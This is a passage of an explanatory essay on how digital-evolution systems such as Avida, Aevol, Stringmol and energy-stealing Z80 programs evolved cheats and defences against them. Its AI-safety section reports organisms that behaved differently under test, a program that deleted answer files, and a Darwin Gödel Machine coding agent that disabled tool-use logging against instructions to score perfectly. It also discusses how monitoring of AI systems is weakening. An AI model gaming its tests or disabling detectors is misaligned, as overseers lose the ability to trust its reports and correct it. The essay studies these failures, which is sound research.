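Charles Ofria, a co-author of both the EQU and the parasite studies, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can cope by performing functions that speed up their programs or by becoming less vulnerable to mutation, and he wanted to study only the second. So he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated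 faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop replicating. They passed the tests because they appeared not to replicate. In the main population, they replicated faster than before. Lehman and colleagues describe them as "playing dead" in front of a predator.

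The organisms needed no notion of a test for this to happen. They already read inputs to perform logic functions, so mutations could make copying depend on what they read. The test removed fast mutants that copied themselves whatever the input, but not those that happened to stop copying when they read the numbers used in the test.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still went up. The organisms now used the randomness of the inputs to perform the rewarded functions only some of the time. A mutant that performed a function half the time had a 50% chance of appearing no faster than its parent during the test. Mutants that passed could then replicate faster in the main population.

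The method that finally worked was tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer benefited from behaving differently in a separate test, because the check now applied to the behaviour that would have given them the advantage.

### The argument about AI safety

Lehman and colleagues argue that their collection matters for AI safety mainly because of its examples of misspecified fitness functions, which include Ofria's organisms, and not because of convergence with biology. Many AI safety researchers worry about systems that learn to maximise a sensible-looking reward through undesirable behaviour. The anecdotes show how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will produce. In one, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers. With nothing left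 to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. Tierra's parasites add little to this argument because Tierra had no score to misspecify.

They advise looking for loopholes as an adversary would, and expecting to revise a fitness function several times. They also suggest that people who design rewards for AI could practice on digital evolution, since researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do as they gain experience. Even experienced researchers still get comical results, though.

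Ofria's trouble with his test has a loose parallel in the oversight of current AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Typically, one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Like Ofria's test, such a monitor is useful only as long as what it observes reflects what the system will do. But Ofria's organisms did behave differently when tested, while weaker monitoring only makes misbehaviour harder to catch and doesn't show that a model behaves this way.

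The deleted answer files have a closer parallel in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Jeff Clune also co-wrote. The paper describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better performers are more likely to become parents. In one experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the underlying language model, which sometimes produced false reports of having run a tool, such as a set of software tests. The system logged a special marker whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

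One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 without fixing the fault. It had removed the marker logging, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the detector found nothing. The runner-up scored 1.67 without cheating. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

This system is only partly comparable to digital evolution, because a language model proposed its changes, whereas Avida's mutations are random. The cheating agent was only two modifications away from the original, so its exploit probably came more from the model's proposals than from selection.

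## Four later systems in which cheating was held back

Because social cheats like Tierra's avoid the burden of cooperating, they should leave more offspring than cooperators and spread until none are left to exploit. Yet cooperation persisted, at least in part, in experiments with Avida, Aevol and two systems in which programs copy themselves or each other onto their neighbours. The systems differ in why cooperation persisted and in how much of the protection against cheats the researchers built in.

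### Avida: help for organisms with the same marker

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010), Clune, Goldsby and colleagues added instructions to Avida that let an organism donate energy to a neighbour. The ancestor had none of these instructions, but mutations could add them. In each donation, the giver lost 5 units of energy and the recipient gained 50, and an organism could make at most 100 donations in its life. Extra energy let an organism run its program faster and compete better for space. After the populations had evolved, the researchers counted how often the organisms used each instruction.

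Donating to a random neighbour was a losing strategy, and organisms used the instruction for it less often than a control instruction that did nothing. Donating to a parent or offspring succeeded, and organisms evolved to make nearly 100 such donations each. When they could also donate to any neighbour whose genome was more than 85% the same, they made about 90 donations of that kind and fewer than 10 to kin. This fits inclusive fitness theory, which predicts that a gene for altruism spreads if enough of the benefit goes to its other carriers.

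A gene could direct help to its carriers more accurately if it also gave them a visible marker. Biologists call such a gene a green beard gene, after a thought experiment in which a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. But a mutant might keep the beard and stop helping. It would receive help without giving any, so it would outcompete the helpers, and the beard would no longer indicate who helps.

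Clune and colleagues' system tested each newborn and counted it as bearded only if it used the green-beard instruction at least once, which excluded complete non-helpers. Organisms could still cheat by doing the minimum. Suppose every organism makes two donations and receives two. Each gains 100 units and gives up 10, for a net gain of 90. A mutant that makes only one donation still qualifies for help, and its net gain is 95. Green-beard donations stayed rare, and organisms mostly donated to similar neighbours instead. When the researchers required 25, 50 or 100 donations to qualify, the average number of donations rose to about the requirement but not much further.

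Without a fixed requirement, altruism rose stably only when the marker changed along with the level of altruism. Organisms donated only to neighbours that made exactly as many donations as they did, so the number of donations itself served as the marker. A mutant that cut its donations from 50 to 49 could no longer receive anything from those that made 50. Donations climbed close to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients differed by about 53 mutations on average, compared with 14 when organisms donated to kin, so donations under the new rule reached recipients that kinship would have missed.

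Kinship can hold back cheats even without a marker. "Kin-cheaters", which Goings and colleagues studied in Avida in 2004, accept help from relatives but give less in return. Clune and colleagues describe how kin-cheaters might limit their own success, in a thought experiment that they did not trace in the runs. Only close relatives help a kin-cheater, and its descendants tend to replace those relatives. The cheats then have only each other for help, and more generous families outcompete them.

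Clune and colleagues supplied the donation instructions, the tenfold return and a marker that couldn't be faked, while evolution determined how often organisms donated and by which rule. They think a natural gene is unlikely to change its marker, its level of altruism and its choice of recipients all at once. Their experiment is better evidence of what a reliable marker would need to do than of how one could evolve.

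### Aevol: cooperation genes that overlap vital ones

In the Aevol experiments, organisms could secrete a substance that spread to neighbouring cells and benefited every organism there. The more an organism secreted, the more it lowered its own fitness, in proportion to the amount. An organism that secreted nothing avoided this loss and still benefited from what its neighbours produced.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers first set a small penalty for secretion, so that it would evolve, and then raised the penalty. Most populations quickly lost all their secretion genes. Some consistently kept theirs, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, looked through the genomes by hand and found that many of the surviving secretion genes overlapped with genes for metabolism. He had never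 heard of overlapping genes and thought they were probably an uninteresting quirk of Aevol, until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that they also occur in nature.

Aevol reads its genomes of zeros and ones in groups of three and can start at different positions, so two genes can overlap. For example, the sequence 0110100 gives 011 and 010 when read from its first digit, and 110 and 100 when read from its second, so a mutation in the third digit changes a group in both readings. Genes can also overlap on opposite strands of the double-stranded genome. If one of the two genes is for secretion and the other for metabolism, a mutation that stops secretion will often damage metabolism too. The resulting cheat avoids the burden of secretion but is worse at living and reproducing.

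The published experiments were less clear-cut than the anecdote. In *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013) bred 50 ancestral cooperators by selecting directly for the secretion traits, as if they benefited only the organism that had them. Once secretion carried a fitness penalty and its benefit was shared, it fell sharply in every population, though how much remained depended on the ancestor.

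Populations kept secreting more if more of their ancestor's secretion genes overlapped with metabolic genes or shared an operon with them. An operon is a group of genes with a common start signal, so a mutation that disables the signal disables them all. Frénoy and colleagues made many mutants of each ancestor to test whether these links made cheating harmful to the cheat. In ancestors with more links, fewer mutations reduced secretion without harming metabolism, and these ancestors' descendants resisted cheats better.

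In a second experiment, secretion evolved from ancestors that had none, without direct selection for it. When secretion greatly reduced the secretor's fitness, secretion genes were linked to metabolic genes more often than metabolic genes were to each other. When it reduced fitness only slightly, there was no such difference. Frénoy and colleagues conclude that selection indirectly favours this protective linkage. Much of the pattern could also arise because secretion genes appear all over the genome and the unprotected ones disappear.

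Cheating is held back in a similar way in some microbes. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, some cells cooperate by helping to form a stalk. A gene involved in this also has other effects, so mutants that cheat by losing it are directly harmed. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, one signalling system controls both shared products and products that only the cell itself uses, so a mutant that cheats by losing the system loses both. In these microbes, a single gene or control system has several effects, whereas Aevol's overlapping genes have separate effects but share a stretch of DNA.

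Aevol's designers supplied the two strands and the rules for reading them, but no setting determines how often genes overlap. Overlap may not protect the secretion gene permanently, because Aevol's mutations include duplications. An organism with a spare copy of the metabolic gene could in principle lose the secretion gene without harm.

### Stringmol: slower copying as a defence

Programs in Stringmol are strings of symbols, and a string cooperates by copying another. When two neighbouring strings bind, one normally copies the other symbol by symbol and then cuts the copy loose. No string copies itself, though identical strings can copy each other, so the time a string spends copying benefits another string. A parasite is a string that others copy but that can't copy them in return. Like Tierra's first parasite, it can be shorter than its host and so quicker to copy. Stringmol therefore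 meets the main assumption of the argument that parasites are inevitable, which is that one replicator's machinery will copy another's genome.

In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started each of 20 runs with 100 hand-written replicators, each 65 symbols long, on a grid of 12,500 cells. Parasites appeared almost immediately. Twelve runs ended in extinction, and the other eight were still going after 2 million time steps. In earlier versions without a grid, parasites could destroy the whole population at any time. On the grid, replicators spread into empty space and parasites followed, so some replicators could stay ahead.

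The researchers followed one surviving run in detail. Early on, a replicator took 230 steps to copy another replicator and 188 to copy a parasite. By step 600,000, the dominant replicators were shorter but had evolved a "self-scan", in which a string overwrites itself with its own code before it copies its partner. The self-scan delays the copying of replicators and parasites equally, which reduces the parasites' relative advantage. If copying takes 100 steps for a replicator and 50 for a parasite, parasites multiply twice as fast. Adding 100 steps to every copy makes the times 200 and 150, so parasites multiply only a third faster.

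The published timings don't show the gap narrowing this way. With the self-scan, copying took 183 steps for a replicator and 129 for a parasite, so the parasite's speed advantage had grown from about 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold. But both strings had changed by then, and the gap might have been even wider without the self-scan. Hickinbotham and colleagues don't give timings for the same pair without it.

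By step 680,000, some replicators had a more direct defence. Partway through the reaction, they passed control to their partner's code, and they began copying only if that code passed control back. An identical replicator did so, but an older parasite lacked the necessary instructions, so it got no copy and spent 218 steps in a useless reaction. The defence also slowed replication, since copying another replicator now took 262 steps.

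New parasites soon got past this check. Most were mutated replicators rather than descendants of older parasites, so they could inherit the code needed to pass. The replicators then evolved two more checks. A parasite needed so much code to pass them all that it was not much shorter than a replicator, and so gained little. By step 1.5 million, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic, or just under 6%, and the grid was almost full. With so few parasites, the defences now hindered replicators more than they helped. Replicators lost some of them, and by step 2 million parasites had returned.

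All the surviving runs evolved a self-scan and some way of checking the partner's code. They also evolved a new way of binding that made parasites stick to each other, which left the parasites less time to exploit replicators. Because these defences evolved repeatedly, the evidence is stronger than Ray's account of a single arms race in Tierra. Hickinbotham and colleagues supplied the first replicator, the grid and the rule that strings copy others, but they did not supply the parasites or the defences.

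### Machine-code programs that can steal energy

The last of the four systems starts without a hand-written ancestor. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-copying programs can arise from random code when programs run in pairs and can overwrite each other. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues added a limited supply of energy and an instruction called STEAL.

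The simulation starts with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for a modified version of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and joins a partner to form a shared 64-byte memory. Both programs run at once. Each instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to execute the next one. To reproduce, a program must overwrite its partner with its own code. An efficient copier needs only 11 bytes, so copying uses about 11 units. The two halves then separate, and programs keep unused energy up to a limit of 255 units.

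STEAL takes energy from the partner, but the thief receives only 80% of it. If each theft takes 16 units, the thief gains 12.8 and the other 3.2 are lost. A program's change in energy over one encounter is then:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 16 = −3 |
| Program steals | 24 − 11 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 24 − 11 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

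Stealing here is a prisoner's dilemma. A program ends up with more energy if it steals, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. In standard models, stealing takes over when partners meet at random and can't remember earlier encounters. In the evolved populations, however, it stayed rare under those conditions.

Jha and colleagues suggest that thieves starve themselves. Suppose that both programs have only their 24 units and the thief steals each time it writes one of its 11 bytes. Each write then costs one unit and destroys another 20% of the amount stolen. The pair runs out of energy before the thief has finished copying itself if

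11 × (1 + 0.2 × theft) > 48,

which means a theft of more than about 16.8 units per write. The theft of 16 in the table falls just short, since 11 such writes use 46.2 units. At 32 units, they would use 81.4. Even below the limit, stealing slows both programs down, because their speed depends on their combined energy, and slower copying leaves more time for harmful mutations.

Programs that don't steal can meanwhile store energy. A program that starts with 24 units and gains 13 from each encounter with another non-thief reaches the limit of 255 after 18 encounters. It can then act more often than a thief with less energy. In one recorded encounter, a program with 200 units met a thief with 157. The thief soon had more energy, but the other program had already overwritten one of the thief's STEAL instructions and went on to copy itself over the thief.

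Stealing might also have stayed rare because mutations kept breaking the code for it. Jha and colleagues tested this by turning mutation off. They put working copiers into 1% of a random population and, independently, STEAL instructions into 1%. Thieves never made up more than 20% of the population, and stealing was much less common when each theft took 32 units rather than 16, as expected under the starvation explanation.

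Another test supports that explanation less well. Jha and colleagues varied the size of a theft and the fraction of it that the thief received. If waste limited thieves, they should have done better when stealing was more efficient. But they made up 21% of the population when they received a quarter of what they took and 20% when they received 95%. Averaged over the different efficiencies, their share of the population fell from 31% at thefts of 16 units to 8% at 24, but was 30% at 64, where starvation should be at least as severe as at 24.

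Jha and colleagues accept that wasted energy isn't enough to explain the result, and suggest that the timing of reproduction also matters. In a simplified model, thieves took over when two programs' energy after an encounter determined which one reproduced, but cooperators took over when their energy before the encounter determined it, because the stolen energy came too late to help. Cooperators also won when the timing itself could evolve, as long as mutual theft didn't increase the thieves' energy. The model shows that timing can reverse the outcome, but not that it did so among the machine-code programs.

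Random pairing worked less well when some locations received much more energy than others. Well-mixed populations collapsed into simple programs with little energy. When programs met only their immediate neighbours, populations kept more energy and evolved more complex copiers. These arose in the richer areas and later spread to the poorer ones. Jha and colleagues describe the collapse as a loss of energy and complexity, not as a takeover by thieves.

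They built much of this dilemma into the system. Theft always destroyed energy in the main experiments, and they excluded perfectly efficient theft because it would only have moved energy from one program to another. The "cooperators" cooperate only in that they don't steal energy while copying themselves. They still reproduce by overwriting other programs, which is more destructive than what Tierra's first parasite did to its hosts.

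Selection did not always keep stealing rare. In one variant, programs with more than 128 units of energy received no further income, so they could gain energy only from their partners. The program with more energy always ran first, and programs could share energy as well as steal it. When each theft took a fixed 16 units and executing instructions used energy, stealing spread through much of the population.
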